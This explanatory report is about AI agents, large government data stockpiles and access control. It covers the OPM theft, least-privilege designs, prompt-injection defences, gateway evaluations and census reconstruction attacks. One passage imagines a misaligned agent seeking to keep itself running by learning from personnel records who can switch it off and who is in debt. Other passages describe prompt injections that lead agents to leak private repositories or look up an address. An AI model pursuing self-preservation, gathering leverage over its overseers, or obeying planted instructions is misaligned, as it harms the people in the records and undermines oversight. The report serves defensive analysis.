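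One supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard when the customer can buy from another. OpenAI agreed a contract with the Pentagon on the evening that Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic. It accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" but kept the right to build in technical limits. According to Windows on Theory, OpenAI's understanding is that its models will not be used for domestic mass surveillance, including by analysing commercial data on people in the United States. If that holds, both companies set much the same limit, and the Pentagon accepted it from OpenAI. But outsiders have little chance of checking how anyone uses a model on classified networks, and the OpenAI contract doesn't cover ICE, the FBI or other domestic agencies.

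### When somebody steals the collection

Someone can steal a stockpile without a contract or a change of government. A single security failure can expose everyone in a large collection.

The standard example is the theft from the Office of Personnel Management, whose files DOGE later obtained. In 2015 the office announced that intruders had taken the background investigations of 21.5 million people. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for a security clearance or a sensitive job, and the other 1.8 million were mostly applicants' spouses and partners. The application form is more than a hundred pages long and asks about debts, drug use, mental health, relatives and foreign friends. The intruders also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints and the personnel files of 4.2 million current and former employees. They took most of the background files in the summer of 2014, and the office didn't discover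 the intrusion until the following April.

American officials blamed China for the theft, and China denied responsibility. The CIA ran its own background checks, so its officers' files weren't in the stolen collection, but that didn't fully protect them. The *Washington Post* reported in 2015 that the agency had withdrawn officers from the embassy in Beijing. The fear was that someone could compare the State Department's records with a list of embassy staff and see who was missing from the records.

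No publicly known catastrophe followed. One reason may be that the files took so much work to read. At ten minutes a file, reading 21.5 million files would take about 3.6 million hours, or about 1,800 people working full-time for a year. A spy service would presumably have searched for a few thousand promising names and ignored the rest. AI agents could read every file, rank people by their access and debts, and keep the results up to date. This would make old stolen data more useful without a new theft, and the owner can't recall the copies.

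To cause a catastrophe, the thief would have to use the stolen data against many people at once. A hostile state preparing for war, for example, might try to bribe or threaten thousands of people who run power stations, military supply depots and communications. It could use the data to work out whom to approach and what they feared. The attempt could still fail, because some targets would report it and a few early reports could warn everyone else. It is also unclear how much the private details would help, since none of the persuasion experiments tested them. In any given year, theft seems more likely to happen than the other routes, but less likely to cause a catastrophe on its own.

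### When an agent pursues goals nobody authorised

Suppose an agency gives an AI agent access to personnel and payment records to look for fraud. Because of a fault in its training, the agent pursues a goal its developers never intended, such as keeping itself running. This is called misalignment. The agent could learn from the records who can switch it off, who approves its access to other systems, and which of those people are in financial trouble. This could become a catastrophe only if the agent could also act on what it learned, the people monitoring it missed what it was doing, and nobody could stop it in time.

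Agents already search for data in ways their developers didn't expect. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had done so on several US government websites, and found that they had reached only public information (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*).

Stix and colleagues argue that society will probably become more exposed to this kind of failure as time goes on. Their "state of vulnerability" is a condition in which AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough capability, resources, affordances and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something sets it off. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Their argument goes like this:

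1. AI systems will keep getting more capable.
2. Economic and strategic pressure will lead institutions to use them for more important work, with wider access and more permissions.
3. Unless society manages these trends carefully, it will therefore probably enter a state of vulnerability.
4. Nobody is likely to eliminate both misalignment and malfunctions.
5. So it is highly unlikely that society will never face a threat of losing control.

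Models have become much more capable since Stix and colleagues wrote this in 2025, so the first premise has held so far. Good evidence also supports the second. The US government has been connecting its databases, and according to Amodei, the military was using Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning by February 2026. Institutions, including courts and the Pentagon, do sometimes withdraw access. But the Pentagon took access away from one company's models to give it to others, which hardly reduces AI's overall access. Europe's rules for health data are a better counterexample, since they were written to let researchers use the records without taking them away.

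The premise about malfunctions is true, since all complicated software fails sometimes, but it supports the argument less than it seems to. Most failures are incoherent. An agent that misreads a column might stop 10,000 pensions by mistake without then hiding the error and resisting correction. Stix and colleagues distinguish between deviations, which cause limited harm; "bounded" loss of control, which causes severe harm but can be contained; and "strict" loss of control, which ends in human extinction. An accidental fault in an agent with a large database could well cause a deviation, and perhaps bounded loss of control. The worst outcomes seem to require a system that keeps working towards a harmful end, so the argument that stockpiles could contribute to them depends mostly on misalignment.

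The conclusion also depends on how the risk changes over time. For illustration, a 1 percent chance of a serious loss of control every year would add up to about 10 percent over a decade and 63 percent over a century. But if the chance started at 1 percent and halved each year as safety methods improved, the total would never reach 2 percent. The claim that a loss of control will eventually happen therefore holds only if the yearly risk doesn't fall quickly. Stix and colleagues partly allow for this, since they recommend holding the state of vulnerability in "perennial suspension" through testing, monitoring and emergency plans, but they don't estimate the probability.

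Even so, the idea is useful for thinking about stockpiles. An institution that connects an agent to its records may notice no change, because the agent does its job well and nothing triggers a failure. But the connection increases what the agent could do if something went wrong.

### Couldn't a powerful agent gather the data itself?

A serious objection to worrying about stockpiles at all is that an agent clever enough to threaten a whole society could surely find out what it needed to know. It could search the web, buy records from brokers, break into databases or ask people. Limiting the government's collections would then inconvenience welfare offices and researchers but make no difference to the agent.

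If an AI system could defeat every institution that opposed it, a ready-made database would only save it some work. Stockpiles matter for agents that could do great harm with the records but would struggle to do so without them. Nobody knows how wide that range of capability is, or how long AI systems will spend in it. If progress is fast, it might be a year or two.

Within that range, prepared data saves time. Investigating 330 million people from their online posts would cost between $330 million and $1.3 billion at the $1 to $4 per person that Lermen and colleagues reported, and it would fail for most of them. A linked national database already contains their names. The time saved matters most when people are trying to stop the agent, because they might succeed while it is still collecting data.

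Gathering data is also easier to notice than querying an existing stockpile. An agent that builds its own collection has to send requests to thousands of outside systems, and the owner of any one of them might see something odd. Querying a database that the agent uses every day looks routine. One closely monitored database could, however, be easier to watch than the whole internet. But the personnel office took most of a year to notice that intruders had copied millions of files, and an authorised agent would look far less suspicious than an intruder.

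Some records can't be replaced. An agent can't ask for a fingerprint from a person who is now in hiding, and it can't easily get people to answer as honestly as they once did. The Dutch filled in their cards when a question about religion seemed harmless. In 1941 the occupiers gathered the data themselves by ordering people to register, and this worked partly because anyone who thought of lying knew about the old cards.

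## How can an agent's access be limited to its task?

An institution can keep a large stockpile of data and still let an agent see very little of it. It does this through access control, the rules and software that determine who may read or change which records. Access control is decades older than AI agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from authentication, which only establishes who is asking, so a program can prove its identity and still not be allowed to read payslips.

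For example, a benefits office might hold 10 million records and ask an agent to check one claim for housing benefit. The agent needs 40 records from three tables: the claim, 26 fortnightly pay records and 13 earlier benefit payments. With the same role as the office's human claims examiners, the agent could read all 10 million records for a year, until the next review of staff access, whereas access granted for this task only would limit it to those 40 records for two hours.

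The role-based grant gives access to 250,000 times as many records as a task-based grant for one claim, and lasts 4,380 times as long. The difference is smaller for the office as a whole, because it has more than one claim to check. With 50,000 claims spread over 2,000 office hours a year, about 50 task-based grants would be active at any moment, covering some 2,000 records. But if one agent went wrong, it could reach only 40 records instead of 10 million.

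### Lists, roles, attributes and tokens

In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) trace the field back to a table that computer scientists developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Each row is a user or program, each column is a file or other object, and each cell lists what that user or program may do with that object. In the benefits office, the cell where the agent's row meets the wages column might contain "read". The full table would be huge and mostly empty, so real systems store the same information in other ways.

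An access control list stores one column of the access matrix. The wages table, for example, has a list of everyone who may read it, and the database checks that list at each request. This makes it easy to see who has access to wages, but when an examiner leaves, somebody has to find every list with that person's name on it.

Role-based access control, which dates from the 1990s, gives permissions to jobs instead of people. An office defines a role called "claims examiner", attaches permissions to it once, and then adds or removes people. This is much less work than setting permissions for each person, and most large organisations do it. But the role has to cover everything any examiner might need on any day, so an agent given the role to check one claim has access to 10 million records.

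Attribute-based access control decides whether to allow each request when it arrives, using facts about the reader, the record and the circumstances. For example, a rule might allow an agent to read a pay record only if the record belongs to the claimant on an open case assigned to that agent. This gets close to the right 40 records without anyone having to list them. But it depends on the facts being correct. If nobody closes an old case, the agent can still read that claimant's pay records.

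The last design gives the agent an unforgeable token that carries a specific right, such as "read these 40 records until 4 p.m." Security engineers call this token a capability, a term unrelated to an AI system's capabilities. Instead of looking up the agent's name on a list, the system grants access to whoever holds the token, as a theatre does with a ticket. Tokens are therefore easy to pass on and easy to limit, but a thief can use a stolen one until it expires, unless the system also ties it to its owner.

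### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out principles for protecting information in computers. The best known is least privilege, under which every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Another, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access, not just the first.

Almost everyone agrees with the principle of least privilege, which is to grant only the access a task needs, but hardly anyone achieves it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1 percent of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, 99.8 percent of which had more access than they needed. Incentives explain much of this,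 since people complain the same day when they lack access, but excess access causes no trouble until somebody misuses it.

In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described an example of such misuse. A company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same folder. A user asked the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf.

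Tokens prevent this trick. If the user has to provide a token for the output file instead of typing its name, they can't choose the billing file, because they have no token for it.

An AI agent can be a confused deputy too. Suppose the housing benefit claimant uploads a letter that includes the line "please confirm my former wife's current address in your reply". An agent with the examiner's role can look up the address and might do so, but one that can access only 40 records can't, however convincing the letter is.

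### Why AI agents strain these designs

Wei and Xiong argue that sixty years of access control rest on the assumption that trusted code sets in advance which requests a program can make. A payroll program runs the same few queries every month, so an administrator can read the code and list the permissions it needs, but an agent decides what to request as it works.

This makes "the access the task requires" hard to define. The agent could judge whether the claimant's income looks plausible by reading only the 26 pay records, or by downloading the whole wages table and comparing the claimant with everybody in the same job. If the agent chooses the second plan and the office then grants only the permissions that plan needs, the office has followed least privilege but still given the agent access to millions of records.

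*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) argues that least privilege has to start with the choice of plan. The agent should first look for a plan that does the job well enough with the permissions it already has, and ask for more only if it finds none. Agents don't reliably do this by themselves. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30 percent of the time.

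Agents also can't reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions in the documents they read. Attackers can exploit this by planting instructions in a document, which is called prompt injection. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported case in which an instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A common type of GitHub token lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access, while summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools.

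When an agent passes work to other agents, limits that hold for each of them can fail for the group. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent that may buy one item asks two other agents to buy it. Each stays within its limit of one, but together they buy two. In the benefits office, agents could pay one emergency grant twice in the same way. The usual remedy is to keep a shared count and check and reserve the allowance in a single step, so two agents can't both claim the last unit. This is harder when a request times out, because nobody knows whether the first payment went through.

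Finally, an agent may act after its approval has lapsed. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent that gets approval for an order and puts it in a queue. Before the order goes out, market conditions change and the agent's trading limit shrinks. A worker program that relies on the order's "approved" status will still send it. To prevent this, Shajari numbers each version of the agent's authority. If the order carries number 41 and the current number is 42, the last checkpoint rejects the order before it reaches the market. Shajari tested this only in simulated trading, where it worked.

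An agent can keep copies of what it has read, so the two-hour limit on the housing claim does little unless the office also wipes the agent's memory when the limit expires.

### Four kinds of control

Zhou and Zhang sort recent research on these problems into four families, which deal with different stages of an agent's work.

A person or a program has to turn a task such as "check this claim" into a policy, which lists what the agent is permitted to do. Conseca has a language model write the policy for each task, using only context that the developer has marked as trustworthy. In the benefits office, that model might see the examiner's request and the case number but not the claimant's uploaded letter, so nothing in the letter could widen the policy. This assumes that the trusted context is trustworthy and contains enough information to get the policy right. If the examiner's request gives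 the wrong case number, the agent gets access to 40 records about the wrong person.

**Identity and delegation.** The office also needs to know which agent is acting, for whom, and with what share of that person's authority. One mechanism is a token that its holder can narrow but never widen, such as a Macaroon, which a system called CAPMAS uses for groups of agents. It works like this:

1. The office's server has a secret key k. It computes a signature s₀ = H(k, token name), where H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.
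2. The claims agent wants a helper to read only the pay records. It computes s₁ = H(s₀, "pay records only") and passes on s₁ without s₀.
3. The helper can add more conditions in the same way. It can't remove one, because it would have to work backwards from s₁ to s₀.
4. The server knows k, so it can recompute the whole chain and check every condition.

The arithmetic guarantees that delegation never adds permissions, but the first token may still be too broad, and the service at the other end may not check all the conditions. Zhou and Zhang describe a policy that lets an agent send one summary to Alice. If the system turns this policy into a credential for sending any mail, the mail server can check the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob.

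One way to limit an agent's access is to check each tool call before it runs. Progent does this by comparing the call and its details with a set of rules. For the housing claim, a rule could allow a query on the wages table only if it includes this claimant's number. Somebody has to approve any looser rule the agent requests. This approach assumes that every call goes through the checker and that each tool works as described. If a software update made a document-reading tool send copies to an outside company, the checker would still allow the calls it allowed before, because the tool's name and inputs would be the same.

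**Tracking where information flows.** Permission to read a salary shouldn't include permission to email it to anyone. A system called CaMeL keeps planning separate from the handling of data. Its interpreter, the program that carries out the plan, records where each value came from and checks the rules before passing a value to a tool. It could allow the claimant's income to go into the office's decision file but block an email that would send that income to an address found in the uploaded letter. This works only if the data is labeled correctly and somebody has written sensible rules for when information may leave. Tracking a single value is also much easier than working out what many permitted answers reveal in combination, and Surapani and colleagues list how to limit such combinations among the main unsolved problems.

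A careful office would want all four. Wei and Xiong compared 55 recent systems with their own five-part model of what agent access control has to cover, and found good solutions for each part but no system that covered them all. (They haven't yet tested their own proposal in use.)

### How well do task-based permissions work?

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how much access a system can remove from an agent based on the agent's task. The September 2026 study used 600 made-up tasks from six departments of a fictional company. Each task's label listed which of 15 permissions it needed, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. The riskiest permissions counted for three points each, the middle group for two and the safest for one, so an agent with all 15 had 31 points of exposure.

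The system grants a permission only if it passes three checks. The department's role must allow it. A small language model, which reads only the task's description, must predict that the task needs it. Finally, the permission must not create a forbidden combination, such as reading a confidential database and making requests to outside websites. Noyan trained the model on 500 of the tasks and tested the system on the other 100.

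| What the agent gets | Exposure removed | Tasks missing a permission they need |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions | 0% | 0% |
| Permissions for the role | 27.9% | 2% |
| Permissions for the role and task | 84.4% | 23% |

Adding the forbidden combinations changed nothing, because the language model had already avoided them.

The 84.4 percent counts all the permissions removed, including those removed by mistake, so a system could score 100 percent by granting nothing. It doesn't measure attacks blocked, because all of the tasks were legitimate and nobody attacked the system. The remaining access is more informative: about 4.9 of the 31 points were left, and only about 0.5 of those were unnecessary. The system left very little excess access partly because it also withheld permissions that tasks needed, and almost a quarter of the tasks would have failed or needed help.

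Before the test, Noyan had decided that a system fit for real use should leave fewer than 10 percent of tasks without a permission they needed, and that at least 90 percent of the permissions it granted should be necessary. None of the settings met both requirements. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, left only 11 percent of tasks without a needed permission at its main setting, but it gave unnecessary permissions to 42 percent of tasks, compared with 23 percent for the small model at the same setting.

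A bigger limitation for data stockpiles is that Noyan's system grants access by tool, with "read the database" as a single permission. An agent checking the housing claim needs that permission, so even a perfect version of the system would give it access to all 10 million records. The study shows that software can often work out from a task's description which tools an agent needs, but not that it can pick out the right 40 records. Unneeded database access made up 34 percent of the remaining excess exposure in the study, and Noyan recommends splitting the permission by how sensitive the data is.

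Noyan also tested what would happen if an attacker got past the language model, leaving only the roles and the forbidden combinations. In three departments, the combinations removed another 11.5 to 13.6 percent of the role's exposure but blocked between 6 and 31 percent of legitimate tasks. In the other three, they had no effect. The system removed permissions before a task began, so it blocked tasks that would not have used both halves of a forbidden pair. These made up 56 of the 57 blocked tasks. Checking during the task should avoid nearly all of those refusals, though Noyan hasn't tested it.

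### Checking actions under attack

*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) tests a gateway that checks an agent's actions, including where they send things and whether they fit the user's request. The test used AgentDojo, a standard set of office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. The researchers replayed the actions that would complete each task and the actions that would achieve each attacker's goal, and recorded which ones the gateway allowed. They did not run a live agent.

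| Type of task | Legitimate tasks allowed | Attackers' goals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Office documents and email | 40 of 40 | 238 of 240 |
| Travel | 20 of 20 | 79 of 120 |
| Banking | 15 of 16 | 143 of 144 |
| Slack, a workplace chat service | 16 of 21 | 63 of 84 |
| All | 91 of 97 | 523 of 588 |

The gateway blocked 89 percent of the attackers' goals and wrongly refused 6 percent of the tasks. It did best where an attack had to send money or files to an unfamiliar destination. In the travel tasks, attackers asked for things like a favourable hotel review, which goes to the usual place and is harmful only in its content. These figures exclude a further 361 cases that couldn't be replayed.

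In five of the six wrongful refusals, the agent was trying to invite someone to Slack using an email address it had found on a web page. The gateway could not verify that the address was genuine, and an attacker could have planted it. The refusals therefore had some justification, but the users' invitations still weren't sent.

The 6 percent here and Noyan's 23 percent aren't directly comparable. Noyan's system has to predict every permission before the work starts, while the gateway evaluates one action at a time, using the details of that action. The gateway's task is probably easier. But the agent it monitors keeps full access throughout, so anything the gateway misses can go ahead.

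A separate test in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* used 1,093 harmful requests and 555 legitimate ones to measure the effect of the operator making the rules stricter.

| Setting | Harmful requests stopped | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| Moderate | 91.7% | 37.7% |
| Balanced | 83.0% | 18.6% |
| The researchers' choice | 74.6% | 4.7% |

Moving from the setting the researchers chose to the strictest one stops another 25 percent of the harmful requests but also refuses another 85 percent of the legitimate ones. *MetaPermit* (2026), which describes another access system for agents, measures this trade-off by the share of cases that are both secure and finished, so a defence that stops an agent from doing anything scores zero.

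### What narrow access costs

Limiting an agent's access to each task takes little computing. Noyan trained the small model in about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, and published tests of similar models suggest that each decision would take well under a second. Organisations settled for assigning access by role because changing a person's access for every task would have taken up somebody's working day. That reason mostly no longer applies to agents, because their tasks arrive as text that software can read.

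The larger burden is on people's time. If the benefits office checked 50,000 claims a year and 23 percent of them ran into a missing permission, someone would have to handle 11,500 requests. At two minutes each, that would take about 380 hours. The office could spare the time, but the person handling the requests would probably stop reading them.

*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this consent fatigue. It compares it to an attack in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person taps "approve" to make them stop. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93 percent of the permission requests from its coding agent. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because the approved requests may all have been fine. To find out, someone would have to include requests that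 users should refuse and count how many they do refuse.

Parkinson and colleagues propose replacing many of these prompts with a budget. An agent starts with a little access and can lease more for a limited time, within bounds its owner has set. More powerful access uses up the budget faster. In their illustration, reading uses 1 unit, writing 3 and administering 9. Access also uses more of the budget as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of three things: text from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. The system multiplies the units by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination that the agent has already held. The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three and 3 with two, and the system refuses the third however much budget remains.

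In the housing claim, an agent that has read the claimant's letter, which is untrusted text, and the pay records, which are sensitive data, can't also send email in that session. The office would need a person or a separate program to send the decision. Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested the idea, and they leave open whether agents would use the prices sensibly.

### Does narrow access make an agent useless?

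For the housing claim, the agent should have access only to the 40 records it needs, because the other 9,999,960 would mostly distract it. If the claimant turns out to have had a second job, the agent can request another 26 pay records.

The objection is much stronger for tasks where nobody knows in advance which records matter. An agent that can see only one claim won't notice that 300 claimants share a bank account, so a rule that limits it to one claim prevents it from finding fraud rings. The agent also lacks base rates for judging the claim, such as what a hotel cleaner normally earns.

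Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising such work in stages. The agent first gets limited access to explore, then asks for more once it can explain what it needs. The Social Security Administration's old limits on its human fraud reviewers worked similarly. In the benefits office, one program could search all the claims for shared bank accounts and return only the case numbers, and an agent could then get access to those cases. This keeps most of the benefit of broad access when the office knows what pattern to look for. It keeps less in open-ended research, where the office may have to choose between broad access and a less useful agent.

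### Would the limits hold against a stronger agent?

Noyan argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it is. The model that predicts permissions takes only the task as input, not the agent's reasoning, so it doesn't need to be smarter than the agent. This is an advantage over monitoring, where a capable agent might learn to make its misuse look harmless.

But NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited access may exploit a software flaw or find and use a forgotten password. Noyan also assumes that the system granting permissions is secure and that nobody has tampered with the task description. If an attacker can change "check this claim" to "check all claims for this region", the system will grant the wider access. A narrow grant therefore removes the easy route to the data, but how much that helps against a very capable agent depends on how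 secure the rest of the system is.

These limits also don't restrain the institution itself. The head of the benefits office can expand an agent's access from 40 records to 10 million in an afternoon, much as a new acting head of Social Security expanded access for DOGE.

### Standards for agent identity

An office can't give an agent its own narrow permissions if the agent logs in as somebody else. According to NIST, people commonly share their own passwords with agents, so the office can't tell the person's actions from the agent's. NIST wants each agent to have its own identity, tied to the person or system that runs it, and short-lived credentials that cover only what it needs.

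Much of the technology already exists. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many "allow this app to access your account" buttons, lets a user delegate limited access without sharing a password. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more detailed permissions, so an agent could request access to just the claimant's 40 records, whereas an older request might cover wage data in general. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, is meant to preserve these limits when one agent passes work to another.

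NIST's own project on agents is at an early stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST (2026) took comments until April 2, including on how to audit agents and limit prompt injection. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. On September 15, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse, and on October 27 it published a post on design principles for managing agents' identities.

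The project's official page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments and lists a draft project plan as a later step. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.) In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledged that the US government has no unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). An agency queried by another agency's agent may therefore struggle to tell which agent sent the query, let alone which task the agent was working on.

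Even finished standards help only where people apply them properly. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. About 41 percent made their tools available without checking who was asking. The survey's researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

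## What can an agent infer from data it is allowed to read?

An agent that isn't allowed to open anyone's pay record can sometimes still work out what someone earns. Suppose an office lets the agent ask only for average salaries. The agent asks about a team of ten and gets 50,000. It then asks about the nine who joined before June and gets 49,000. The ten earn 500,000 in total and the nine earn 441,000, so the tenth, who joined in June, earns 59,000.

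Statisticians call this differencing. It is a simple case of the aggregation problem, because the office allowed both requests, but together they reveal a salary it meant to protect. A rule against questions about fewer than five people would not have blocked either request.

The office could check each new question against its earlier answers and refuse the second question. But it would have to keep a record of every answer it had given to anyone, and it can't know what the agent has learned elsewhere. If the other nine salaries are on a union's website, the agent can work out the tenth from the first average alone.

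### Rebuilding the 2010 census from its own tables

Software can reconstruct much of a database from enough published figures. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) did this with the US Census Bureau's tables in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. Many of them worked at the Bureau, so they could check the results against the confidential answers.

The Census Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, most of them in tables that went down to single blocks. To protect people's privacy, it had first swapped the locations of some households. For example, it might swap an Asian American household with one on the next block that was identical except for race (North Carolina OSBM, 2026).

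One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table lists the resident as white, another as a man aged 25 to 29, and a third as not Hispanic. No table contains the full description, but anyone who reads all three can work it out.

In a larger block, each count is an equation that a correct list of residents must satisfy. If a table counts two black women aged 55 to 59, the list must include exactly two. Abowd and colleagues gave the counts from 34 sets of tables to standard optimisation software, which searched for a list that matched them all. Only one list fits the counts for one block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama.

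They also calculated how much any two lists that fit the tables could differ. With ages grouped into 38 bands, only one list was possible in 70 percent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An outsider can confirm this without seeing any confidential data. With 32 sets of tables instead of 34, such blocks were home to 83 million people, so the two additional sets about race exposed another 14 million.

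The reconstructed records have no names, so Abowd and colleagues added them by matching block, sex and age with other lists. They then checked whether they had the right race and ethnicity for each person. With commercial lists from around 2010, they matched 166 million people and were right about 68 million (41 percent). With an ideal list, whose details came from the census, they matched 268 million and were right about 209 million (78 percent).

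Critics said that guessing would work as well as the attack, and they were right for the country as a whole. The table uses the ideal list to compare the attack with two kinds of guess.

| Source of the person's race and ethnicity | Correct for all matched people | Correct for the most exposed people |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed record | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Most common answer in the block | 76.6% | 2.5% |
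| Random guess in proportion to the block's answers | 66.3% | 20.2% |

The most exposed people were the 3.36 million who differed from the majority in their block, had no one else of their sex and age band there, and lived in a block with only one possible list. The attack matched 2.42 million of them and was right about 2.30 million. Assuming that they were like the majority gave the wrong answer for nearly all of them.

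Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected to an earlier claim that the method could identify 179 million people. He argued that a practically infinite number of lists fit the tables and that each would assign different identities. This objection does not hold for the 97 million people for whom the later calculation found only one possible list. Nationwide, no alternative list could change more than about 20 percent of the records.

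The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued that random guessing would beat the attack. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) replies that they actually calculated the chance that a random block contains somebody of a given age and sex. That calculation lets one resident count as a match for many guesses.

The remaining disagreement is mostly over how much the leak matters. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) accepts that a newer attack clearly beats a simple statistical guess, but calls the result "arguably not a meaningful risk". An attacker must already know your name, address, sex and age, and learns only your race and ethnicity, which your neighbours can probably see. Abowd and colleagues respond that the same method could reveal a same-sex marriage or an adopted child, though they didn't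 test this. They also say it requires only modest skills, so a current AI agent should have little trouble carrying it out.

### Adding noise, and keeping count of it

Accurate guesses about a person don't always depend on that person's data. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7 percent of residents identified only as white in the 2020 census, so anyone can guess a resident's race with 96.7 percent confidence. The guess would be just as accurate if that resident had never answered the census. Abowd and colleagues therefore say a breach occurs only when an attacker learns something because a person's own record is in the data.

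Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, makes this idea precise. A system adds random noise to its answers, so that any given answer would be almost as likely if one person's record were different:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S]

Here M is the procedure that produces the answer, D and D′ are any two databases that differ in one person's record, and S is any set of possible answers. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so changing your record can make any result at most about 10.5 percent more likely.

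In a common version, the typical size of the noise is the most that one person could change the answer, divided by ε. If salaries run from 0 to 200,000, one person can change a total by at most 200,000, so at ε = 0.1 the noise on the total is typically about 2 million. That shifts the average by only about 2 for a million people, but by about 200,000 for the team of ten, so differencing gives no useful estimate of one member's salary.

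The protection weakens with each query. An agent that asks the same question 100 times, and gets fresh noise each time, can average most of the noise away. Under the basic composition rule, the values of ε add up, so 100 queries at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 10. The factor e^ε is then about 22,000, so the guarantee is very weak.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that you have a certain illness. One answer at ε = 0.1 can raise that estimate to at most 1.1 in 1,000, but the guarantee for 100 answers allows it to reach 96 percent. A more careful calculation lowers the total ε from 10 to about 6.3 if we allow a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails, and the agent's estimate could still reach 35 percent. These figures are upper limits, and the agent may learn much less.

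The Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census. When Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 system to the 2010 data and repeated their attack, it was correct for only 22 percent of the most exposed people it matched, roughly as accurate as random guessing. When they instead swapped the locations of half of all homes, the attack was correct for 78 percent.

The Bureau can no longer use this protection for new official statistics, apart from some products already under way. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned noise at the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The two agencies must instead make figures coarser, for instance by grouping ages, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had raised concerns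 about accuracy and trust. It says the ban also covers swapping and made-up ("synthetic") records, and that the permitted methods can reduce detail about small places and groups.

The accuracy complaint is reasonable, since noise that is negligible in a state's total can ruin the figures for a village. But the change also has drawbacks. In September The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, complained that the change had indefinitely delayed the 2025 one-year results of the Bureau's large annual survey. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, write that the order moves the review of privacy risks closer to the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau has called insufficient.

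Coarser tables give an attacker fewer equations, so they may protect people well if they are coarse enough. But they have no running total like ε, so it is hard to tell how much all the tables together reveal. The order covers only those two bureaus' statistical products, so a benefits office could still add noise to the averages its agent sees.

### Why noise doesn't help with a named person's case

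Differential privacy limits how much an answer can depend on one person's record, but a decision about that person has to depend on it. Suppose an agent should approve a housing claim if the claimant earns 12,000 and refuse it if the claimant earns 40,000. To be right 95 percent of the time in both cases, it must approve with probability 0.95 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. The ratio of those probabilities is 19, which requires an ε of at least 2.9 for a single decision. At ε = 0.1, the agent could be right at most 52.5 percent of the time.

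The agent needs exact records, and a task-based permission can limit it to the relevant ones, but it may still infer more from them than the claim requires. A claimant's pay records might show union dues, a court order for child support, or six weeks of sick pay. The office can remove the columns that the decision doesn't need, but the agent still needs the pay figures, and a drop in pay could suggest an illness.

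### When agents share results

Separate limits on each agent can also fail here when agents work together, as they did when two agents each bought one item. One agent can ask for the average of the ten salaries and another for the average of the nine. Neither agent's log looks odd, but they can calculate the tenth salary by comparing answers. Separate budgets for noisy answers have the same problem. If ten agents each have a budget of ε = 1 and pool what they learn, the total is again 10.

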